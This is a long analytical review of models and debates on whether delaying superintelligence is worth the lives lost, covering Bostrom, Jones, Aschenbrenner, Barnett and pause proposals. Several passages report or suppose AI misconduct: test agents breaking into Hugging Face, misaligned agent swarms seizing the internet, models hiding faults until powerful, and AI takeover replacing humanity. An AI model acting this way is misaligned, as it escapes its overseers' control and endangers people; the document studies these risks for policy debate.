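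The omission matters because a fairly modest improvement in medicine would change the timing. In the basic model, with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the best wait would rise from eight months to more than eight and a half years if people could expect 100 more years without superintelligence instead of 40. The go/no-go limit would fall only from 97 to 93 percent. Better medicine gives people time to wait for a safer launch without making the long life that superintelligence could bring less attractive.

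### What people want besides a long life

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what living people value. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A calculation that counts only people alive today can still include these wishes.

Bostrom agreed that people care about their relatives and want the world not to end. He argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He thought the wish that the world not end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had planned but postponed. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but that it might form part of a more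 plausible view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks. He expects that they would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and survey answers about such a strange choice might be unreliable. But Bostrom's figure for risk aversion comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds when people risk extinction for a chance at a thousand years of life.

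Even a small concern for something other than one's own lifespan can justify a much longer wait. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, life expectancy is highest with a wait of eight months, at about 1,120 more years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent. They could wait this long because life expectancy falls slowly as the wait extends past the best date.

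### Whether the paper recommends anything

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His reasons are that nobody controls the launch date, that a pause can have harmful side effects, and that the models leave out future generations. Haggstrom regards such disclaimers as a way for Bostrom to escape responsibility for reckless advice, and complains that Bostrom does not discuss asking humanity for its consent. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, which Bostrom conceded was plausible.

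Bostrom's paper offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion. One version says it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while another says "plausible", which fits the results better. Anyone who cites the models against a delay of several years has to claim that the present risk is low, that safety research is very slow, or that it is fast enough for a shorter wait to be sufficient. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's basic model supports a delay of more than nine years, even with a death rate three times too high.

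## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's models measure the benefit of AI mainly in years of life. Economists usually start with income and ask how much risk of death people should accept to become richer. Much of the later work builds on or disputes the answer that Stanford economist Charles Jones gave in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which was published in a journal in 2024.

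### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner, in effect a government, that seeks to maximize people's expected wellbeing and can choose how many years to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, income per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Both the growth and the danger end when the planner switches the AI off. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

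Another year of AI makes everyone richer by g but puts a share δ of the value of their lives at risk. The planner should continue until the gain and the loss are equal:

**Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ**

For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 times a year's consumption. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction, running it for another year gains people 10 percent of a year's consumption and loses them an expected 6 percent (1 percent × 6), so the planner runs it. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and the planner never switches the AI on.

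How long the planner continues depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists describe this with γ, the curvature of utility, where utility means the wellbeing that income brings. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. With a γ of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table gives Jones's results for 10 percent growth and a risk of 1 percent a year.

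| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Income multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People who already have good food, a home and a doctor would lose a great deal by dying and gain fairly little from another pay rise. With a γ of 2, Jones's figures imply that the average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any income could bring. Even infinite income would therefore not be worth a risk of death above one in seven, even if the alternative were no growth at all. With logarithmic utility, wellbeing has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and much work in economics uses a γ above 1.

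Bostrom's γ of about 0.26 is consistent with this because it describes how people value extra years of life, which lose value much more slowly than extra dollars.

### When AI also lengthens lives

That difference is central to Jones's second model, in which the planner decides once and for all whether to adopt AI. Without AI, income grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk that everyone dies. If people survive, either growth rises to 10 percent a year or income immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI is still better than never adopting it.

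| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year. With a death rate of 1 percent, the future is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A planner who cared only about longer lives would accept an extinction risk of 1 − 50 ÷ 67, or 25 percent, and growth adds only a few percentage points to that.

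This is the strongest economic form of the invisible graveyard argument. Much of the extra income might be spent on luxuries, but Jones describes extra years of life as being "in the same units" as extinction risk.

But this result depends on a very large medical benefit. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 to 110 years instead of 200, Jones's formula would give a limit of about 9 percent with a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth. Like Bostrom's simplest model, the formula leaves out the option of waiting. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and that his limits apply once it can't.

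His second model can also be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. With a γ of 2, 10 percent growth, a halved death rate and an initial risk of 10 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5 percent. The planner would wait a year for this reduction of half a percentage point, even though the same planner would accept a 29 percent risk rather than do without AI.

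Giving the distant future more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI does not save lives, but raises it if AI does. With infinite income and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves. The calculation includes people not yet born, and part of the reason for the rise is that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler example without this permanent increase in growth. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting, including that of people not yet born, would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

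### A pause that improves safety

Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes two changes to Jones's first model. The economy now grows by 2 percent a year even when the AI is off, and the risk comes gradually instead of all at once. People who will become richer anyway have less reason to accept the risk, so with nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With a γ of 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

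Houlden then let the planner pause for six months before starting an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In the best case it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, while in others it lowers that value by around 0.4 percent. By his figures, a pause helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.9 percent.

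A pause helps most when people are least cautious about taking risks for more income, because they would run the AI for decades and even a small cut in the yearly risk would add up. More cautious people would switch it off after a few years, so they have less risk to remove.

Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting cut the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. In his original results, the best pause was five or 13 years in some cases, but in many others it was best not to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. In his corrected version, some pause is best in more cases, so the original results understated the value of long pauses in his model. He also warned against taking the numbers literally, and pointed out that a pause makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work.

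### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

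His main estimate is that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It rests on these assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Only people alive today count.

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount to spend would fall to 5.9 percent of GDP. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so the case for spending something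 is much stronger than the case for spending 15.8 percent.

One of Jones's two papers supports accepting large risks, and the other supports spending heavily to remove a small one. These conclusions are consistent because both follow from the high value that people place on staying alive, which makes cures and safety both worth a great deal. Unlike delay, spending on safety need not postpone any cures, so people worried about the invisible graveyard should prefer it wherever spending would reduce the risk as much.

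Governments have spent much less on extinction risks than such calculations recommend. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) examined American spending on deflecting asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion had reduced the risk to the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, saving roughly 4,100 lives in expectation. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark in Jones's paper. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that governments can neglect the deaths that caution would prevent as well as those it causes.

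### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

In Jones's first model, switching off the AI makes the world perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to such models because a world that stops developing technology is still in danger from any risky technologies it already has, such as nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the basic argument in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In the essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he wrote that when growth is faster, "people are richer sooner, so they value life more sooner". They then move resources into safety, and the yearly risk, which had been rising, begins to fall. Like Jones's results, this depends on how quickly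 extra income loses its value. When it does so quickly, people are less willing to take risks for growth, but growth also makes them more willing to pay for safety.

The optimistic outcome is not guaranteed. According to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes much harder.

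Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version distinguishes two sources of danger. State risk comes from living with a given level of technology and accumulates each year. If a dangerous period carries a 1 percent yearly risk and lasts 50 years, the total risk is 39 percent. Passing through it twice as fast lowers the total to 22 percent. Transition risk comes from developing something new. If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it is done, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk. Faster growth can increase transition risk if running more experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, according to a passage from the 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

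Much of the feared danger from superintelligence is transition risk, which comes from building and launching a system that nobody can control. Launching sooner does not shorten exposure to that risk, and it leaves less time to prepare. Aschenbrenner's argument applies better to engineered viruses and nuclear war, which remain threats from year to year. AI could reduce these threats, for example by speeding up vaccine development, and any estimate of the harm from delaying AI should include the loss of that benefit.

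The argument also concerns growth as a whole, whereas AI rules slow one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back particular technologies may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. In their example, safety improves on a fixed schedule while a dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, said that most people worried about extinction want to devote a larger share of resources to safety, not to slow growth.

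Even where the argument works, its benefits may come too late for people alive today. Aschenbrenner found that faster growth raises extinction risk at first and improves humanity's chances only in the long run. This matters to anyone who counts only the present population, since those people would bear the extra danger and might never see the safer period.

### What the models leave out

In Jones's model, the planner knows exactly how dangerous the AI is, although Jones calls his own risk figures "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the planner would run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk were 1 percent and not at all if it were 2 percent. A planner who thought both equally likely would run it for about seven and a half years. Learning which figure was right before starting would make the expected gain about ten times as large, provided that the answer came quickly. Bostrom's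 model with repeated tests allows for such learning, but Jones's does not.

The models also assume a single planner who counts everyone's losses, whereas competing developers may go ahead when the planner would stop. Jones thinks leaving such decisions to the laboratories is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Chevalier adds that countries may leave others to pay for safety. If one country restricts its developers, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might take greater risks, which would cancel some of the benefit.

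Finally, everyone in the models has the same income and gets the same share of the growth. With a γ of 2, the average American in Jones's first model would start the AI if the yearly risk were below about 1.7 percent. Someone with half the average income would accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice the average only about 0.8 percent. The poor have the most reason to accept the risk, but only if they receive some of the new income. If the owners of AI companies kept all of it, everyone else would face the same risk of death and gain only the cures they could afford.

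## Whether future generations change the answer

The break-even risk reduction shrinks as N, the number of people at stake, grows. For the 8.2 billion people now alive, it is at most 0.83 percentage points for a one-year delay. If another 12 billion people will be born over the next century and they count too, N is about 20 billion and the break-even falls to 0.34 points. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist, it falls much further. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often defend caution about AI on this ground.

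### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10^23 could live there at once, so every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than 10^13 possible lives. Computers built around the stars could run far more minds than planets could support, so if simulated people count, the loss rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

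This resembles the invisible graveyard argument on a cosmic scale, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Because galaxies last for billions of years and a policy might delay settlement by only years or decades, whether humanity ever settles space matters far more than when. He argued that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

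Suppose that a settled universe could support the same number of people for a billion years. Starting one year late loses a billionth of that future. Lowering existential risk by 1 percentage point gains 1 percent of it, which is worth a delay of 10 million years. If humanity is otherwise likely to survive:

**Break-even risk reduction ≈ D ÷ T**

Here T is the number of years the future could last. A one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, about 8 million times less than the 0.83 percentage points required when only people now alive count. The number of people alive at any one time cancels out, because delay and extinction both prevent the same kind of lives. The 68 million deaths that a year's delay might cause are negligible compared with 3 × 10^20 lives that never begin.

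The formula gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. If each year counts 1 percent less than the one before, a one-year delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value, and the break-even rises to about 1 percentage point. Bostrom points out that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting. He also argues for safety rather than delay itself, so the same arithmetic counts against a delay that makes extinction even slightly more likely.

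He gave different advice to people who care only about those already alive. For them, extinction would be a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease, unless some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe. In that case they would need both speed and safety. He works out this trade-off for existing people in his 2026 paper on superintelligence.

### A civilisation without people

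Barnett, who estimated that a ten-year pause would cost 680 million lives, thinks longtermists misapply this reasoning to AI. He set out his case in a 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, and developed it in 2026. Unaligned AIs are systems that do not share human preferences. His premises are:

1. Bostrom's argument concerns catastrophes that leave no civilisation behind, such as the impact of a giant asteroid.
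2. AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive, build their own civilisation and spread through space.
3. AI minds matter morally if they have experiences or preferences, and nobody has shown that their civilisation would be worth less than ours.
4. Even if human control would be better, delay matters in the long run only if it does more than postpone the loss of that control.
5. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure diseases and make people rich.

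If all this is right, extinction by AI would be what Barnett calls a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not leave the universe empty. Those people also stand to gain from AI, so the deaths caused by delay should be weighed on the same scale as the deaths caused by extinction. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that removed 10 percentage points of risk and reject a ten-year delay that removed one point. Both judgments fit the break-even figures for existing people, which are at most 0.83 points for a one-year delay and at most 8.3 points for a ten-year delay.

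Taken literally, however, Barnett's premises imply that a strict utilitarian would refuse to delay AI by a year even to prevent the certain death of everyone alive. If an AI civilisation would be just as good as a human one, the delay would forgo 3 × 10^20 lives and save at most 8.2 billion. Barnett avoids this conclusion because he thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. His argument therefore depends on that scepticism at least as much as on the moral worth of AI.

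### What AI successors would be worth

Some AI catastrophes would leave no AI behind. In a reply to Barnett, Toby Tremlett gave the example of someone using AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before machines can manage without people. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop running. Tremlett thinks extinction by this route is unlikely, but even a small risk of it could matter. If it made up only a thousandth of the total risk, and delay reduced every kind of risk in proportion, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the total risk by one in a million.

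AI systems might also survive without having any experiences. Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that consciousness is probably not rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could also do. But octopuses are weak evidence about computers, because they have nerve cells and bodies, as we do. Dylan Richardson, another of Barnett's readers, guessed there was a 50 percent chance that AI minds would have only brief experiences that end with each task. They might even have bursts of agony, in which case an empty universe could be better.

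A good future also depends on what the AIs would want. Barnett thinks humans set a low standard, since few are utilitarians and most spend their money on themselves and their families. AIs trained on human writing would learn human moral ideas, and might care more about wellbeing than people do. A reader named Ryan replied that most of the value would come from a minority who deliberately create good lives. They could produce far more wellbeing than an economy produces by accident from the same computing power. They might also get computing power cheaply if everyone else were competing for land and status.

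Another reader, Rohin, offered a toy model in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Out of a million possible sets of values, humanity holds a thousand and gives them equal weight. One of them is utilitarianism, so it gets a thousandth of the weight if humans stay in control. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so utilitarianism gets a millionth on average. This thousandfold advantage for humans comes entirely from the assumption that the AI's values are independent of ours. If there were an even chance that the AI copied the human mixture, the advantage would be about twofold.

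Barnett answered that human values also change between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin agreed this was a worry but thought it was a smaller one, since future humans will share more of our background than AIs will.

Some people want humanity to survive whether or not AI would make better use of the universe. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and objects that it puts a biological category above individuals. By his account, its supporters would delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. Yet people who want their grandchildren to live, or their language and music to continue, care about more than a category. Their preference needs no more defence than Barnett's special concern for people now alive. But their preference is not impartial, so they can't support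 it by adding up 10^23 possible lives.

### Whether the effects would last

David Denkenberger objected that Barnett's conclusion requires a universe run by AI to match the value of one run by humans to within one part in a billion. If it were worth 90 percent as much, an AI takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value. A one-year delay would then break even if it lowered the risk of takeover by one in 100 million.

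In February 2026 Barnett replied that this treats human control as permanent once people have prevented a takeover. If people would lose control later anyway, preventing a takeover now gains them only some extra time, which is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but not that it is certain. If the chance is 99 percent, preventing a takeover now saves 1 percent of a tenth of the future's value, or a thousandth. The break-even for a one-year delay is then one in a million, still about 8,000 times lower than the figure for existing people.

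Denkenberger is right about the arithmetic, but a difference in value can guide a decision only if people have some idea which future is better. If AI successors are as likely to be better than humans as worse, by similar amounts, the expected difference is zero. A slight change in that estimate is then enough to decide the matter, in favour of caution if the successors seem worse and against it if they seem better. That supports Barnett's doubts about basing policy on such calculations.

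*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence could let whoever holds power make their values and institutions permanent, for example through a world government or a division of the resources of space. Delay could then improve the long-term future by giving people more time to deliberate, even if it left the risk of extinction unchanged.

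The essay also rejects Bostrom's rule that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. In one of its examples, a world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from biological weapons, but its authoritarian control would make all later life 5 percent less valuable. Bostrom's rule favours this government even though it would lower the expected value of the future. A ban on AI could also lower that value if enforcing it required such a government.

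Concern for AI minds doesn't necessarily favour speed either. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but only after proving that they are aligned, have stable preferences and can handle less important decisions well. The pseudonymous writer guesses that a future without guidance from such AIs would have less than a tenth of the value of one in which AIs pursued a compromise among reasonable moral views. Making the AIs wiser could therefore add far more value than the delay would lose. But Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term measures to prevent a handover, because they make it less likely that one will ever happen.

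People might also mistreat AIs that deserve moral concern. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely hard to avoid both this mistreatment and unaligned AI. A delay would postpone any such mistreatment, but also any good lives the AIs might have.

### Other dangers during the wait

For someone who counts future generations, delay is worthwhile only if it lowers total existential risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He expected each further year of safety research to lower that chance by about 1 percentage point. Using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, he put the risk added by nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar threats at only about 0.003 points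 a year. At those rates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

New technologies are a larger danger. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 from two other groups of human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from these other dangers, so building it first could mean facing only the risk from AI.

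This consideration does not reverse McAleese's result if his other figures are right. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent is about 0.08 points a year, still far below the 1 point that safety research removes. But he expects that research to have diminishing returns eventually. Suppose it removes 2 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, which is 1 point in the first year. If the other dangers continue at the same rate and a successful launch ends them, total risk is lowest after waiting about 120 years, when AI risk has fallen to roughly 4 percent. With the same safety figures, Bostrom's basic model for existing people favours launching at once. With a more realistic death rate, it favours launching after 28 years.

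The result depends on the rate of safety progress, which is a guess. If research removed only 0.05 points a year, less than the other dangers add, delay would increase total risk, and concern for future generations would favour building AI sooner. McAleese would rather slow other dangerous technologies too and speed up protective ones, so that humanity could wait for safer AI without running as many other risks. He acknowledges that this would be difficult to coordinate.

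### How the positions compare

The break-even figures below that count future lives assume a future of a billion years and no discounting.

| Who counts | Break-even for a one-year delay | What this implies for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | Up to 0.83 percentage points | Worthwhile if it removes enough risk; a long delay requires a high initial risk |
| All future people, but not AI minds | About one in a billion | Wait as long as another year lowers total existential risk |
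| Future people and AI minds, if an AI civilisation is worth 90 percent as much as a human one | About one in 100 million | Almost the same as when AI minds do not count |
| Future people and AI minds, if both civilisations are worth the same | No reduction is large enough | Never delay; but if the far future is too unpredictable to count, as Barnett thinks, use the figure for existing people |
| Future people and AI minds, if the AIs' worth depends on how people develop them | Very small, if waiting improves the AIs | Wait if it leads to wiser or better-treated AIs, even if they eventually take over from humans |

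## Whether delay makes AI safer

A delay can save lives only by reducing the probability of extinction or of some smaller disaster. If a rule holds up cures for a year and leaves those dangers unchanged, every death it causes is a pure loss. For extinction, the reduction has two parts:

**ΔP = risk that the extra safety work removes − risk that the delay adds**

For people alive today, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between about 0.017 and 0.83 percentage points, depending on how many deaths AI could prevent and how much later patients would get treatment because of the delay.

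### What the extra time is for

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic case for delay, which is that in some realistic scenarios AI will kill or disempower everyone unless researchers get much more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The essay asks readers who find these scenarios far-fetched what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. Someone can believe the danger is large and still doubt that more time would reduce it.

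Some people who build AI systems think alignment research is behind. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

Hubinger's employer, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He holds this view even though his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting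 on bacteria, whereas he calls today's models a "gold mine of insight". Today's models may look just as primitive in three years, however, and the same comparison would then justify putting off a slowdown again.

Researchers could also use the time to develop better tests. In 2025 Amodei wrote that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had made several breakthroughs but was still behind the rest of AI. If it succeeded, testers could look for hidden aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. That would also shorten later delays, because a regulator with a reliable test could clear a safe model quickly.

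Institutions also need time to respond to AI. In June 2026 Amodei noted that AI models had gone in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. On that timescale, a year's delay would give legislators useful extra time, but it would remove no risk if they did nothing with it.

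### Whether the sick would gain from haste

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that delaying superintelligence leads to more deaths, and they call "now or never" a false choice, because they expect a superintelligence built in haste to kill the sick along with everyone else. They think seriously ill people have better prospects with ordinary medical research, narrow AI and brain preservation, in which technicians preserve a dying person's brain in the hope that doctors can later revive the person.

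Whether this is right depends on the odds. For a patient who will die during the delay unless something saves them, waiting is better if:

**Chance that other methods save the patient > (1 − p) × c**

Here p is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, and c is the chance that a superintelligence that spares people would cure this patient in time. If p is 95 percent and c is 50 percent, the other methods need only a 2.5 percent chance of success to match the patient's chance of being cured after a launch. If p is 20 percent, they need a 40 percent chance. That is far more than most dying patients have, and nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

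The reply therefore works if disaster is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but not for a dying patient who puts the risk at 20 percent and expects a quick cure. Testing and manufacturing could delay a cure, though. If they reduced c to 5 percent, the other methods would need only a 4 percent chance of working, even at a 20 percent risk of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

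### Early and late pauses

In Bostrom's multiphase model, a pause reduces risk the most when it comes after developers have built the dangerous system but before they put it into general use. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk at 5 percent a year before artificial general intelligence exists and at 70 percent a year just after. At those rates, three months of work removes 1.3 percent of the risk in the earlier period and 26 percent in the later one. If the risk starts at 20 percent, these are reductions of about a quarter of a percentage point and five points, for the same number of deaths from delay. The twentyfold difference depends on his rates, which are only illustrative.

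In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts a similar plan as a fallback. He thinks a global pause lasting decades would give humanity the best chance of survival. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to stop just before their rivals catch up, and to spend their whole lead on alignment research with AI that is almost superintelligent. He admits this is dangerous.

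A developer who plans to stop at the last moment also has to know when that is. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down does not help much if the driver can't see the edge. An AI system may do damage before anyone decides to launch it. Agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

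Amodei has since proposed a way to slow down before that stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such waits would gain if developers kept to them from now on:

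| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

By the same model, postponing one pretraining run for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. All these figures are midpoints of wide ranges.

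If a company's own researchers wait before using a new model, the delay should cause few deaths for the time it gains, because the company can still sell the model to hospitals and laboratories. Patients lose only the benefits that later models would have brought sooner. But the waits may be too short to reduce the risk much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models would come between the start of self-improvement and dangerous abilities, so the waits would total only 12 weeks.

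How much a short delay reduces risk depends on the kind of work that remains. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. If it does, extra researchers can't shorten it much, and a one-year delay would remove very little risk. If the main danger is mistakes that a few months of testing would find, most of the benefit of delay would come in the first year.

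Lifland takes the pessimistic view that making the risk very small would take many years. In an online exchange about long pauses, one participant gave the 10-to-30-year scenario only about a 5 percent chance and thought it more useful to try to lower the risk from 40 percent to 20 percent. A reduction of that size would justify up to 24 years of delay for people alive today, even if AI could prevent every death.

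### Learning from use

Many technologies became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and corrected it. In RAND's model of driverless cars, the cars improved as they were driven, so introducing them later also delayed their improvement. Bostrom warns that a pause could deprive the world of the chance to adapt to weaker AI before stronger AI arrives. *Against doom and pause AI* argues that if AI is a roughly normal science, campaigns for a moratorium will probably be counterproductive, because they make it harder to win support for measures such as safety evaluations and criteria for release.

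The events of 2026 partly support this view. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and it led OpenAI to tighten its security and expand its monitoring. Years of theoretical work might not have revealed the same weaknesses. But OpenAI learned about them from a test, so finding them did not require releasing the model to the public.

Correction also works only when people survive the mistake. Developers can fix a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a car that misreads a construction zone, but they can't correct a first error that kills everyone. Correction may also come too late if a model hides its faults until it is powerful enough to act on them. A rule could keep most of the benefit of experience by leaving existing models in use while holding back more powerful ones.

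### Where the work would go

If one developer stops, others may overtake it. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take greater risks.

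An example with invented figures shows how this could make ΔP negative. Suppose the leader's system would carry a 10 percent risk of extinction and a careless rival's would carry 20 percent. A pause lowers the leader's risk to 8 percent but gives the rival a one-in-four chance of finishing first. The total risk is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11 percent, which is worse than the 10 percent without a pause. If the rival's chance were only one in ten, the total would be 9.2 percent and the pause would help.

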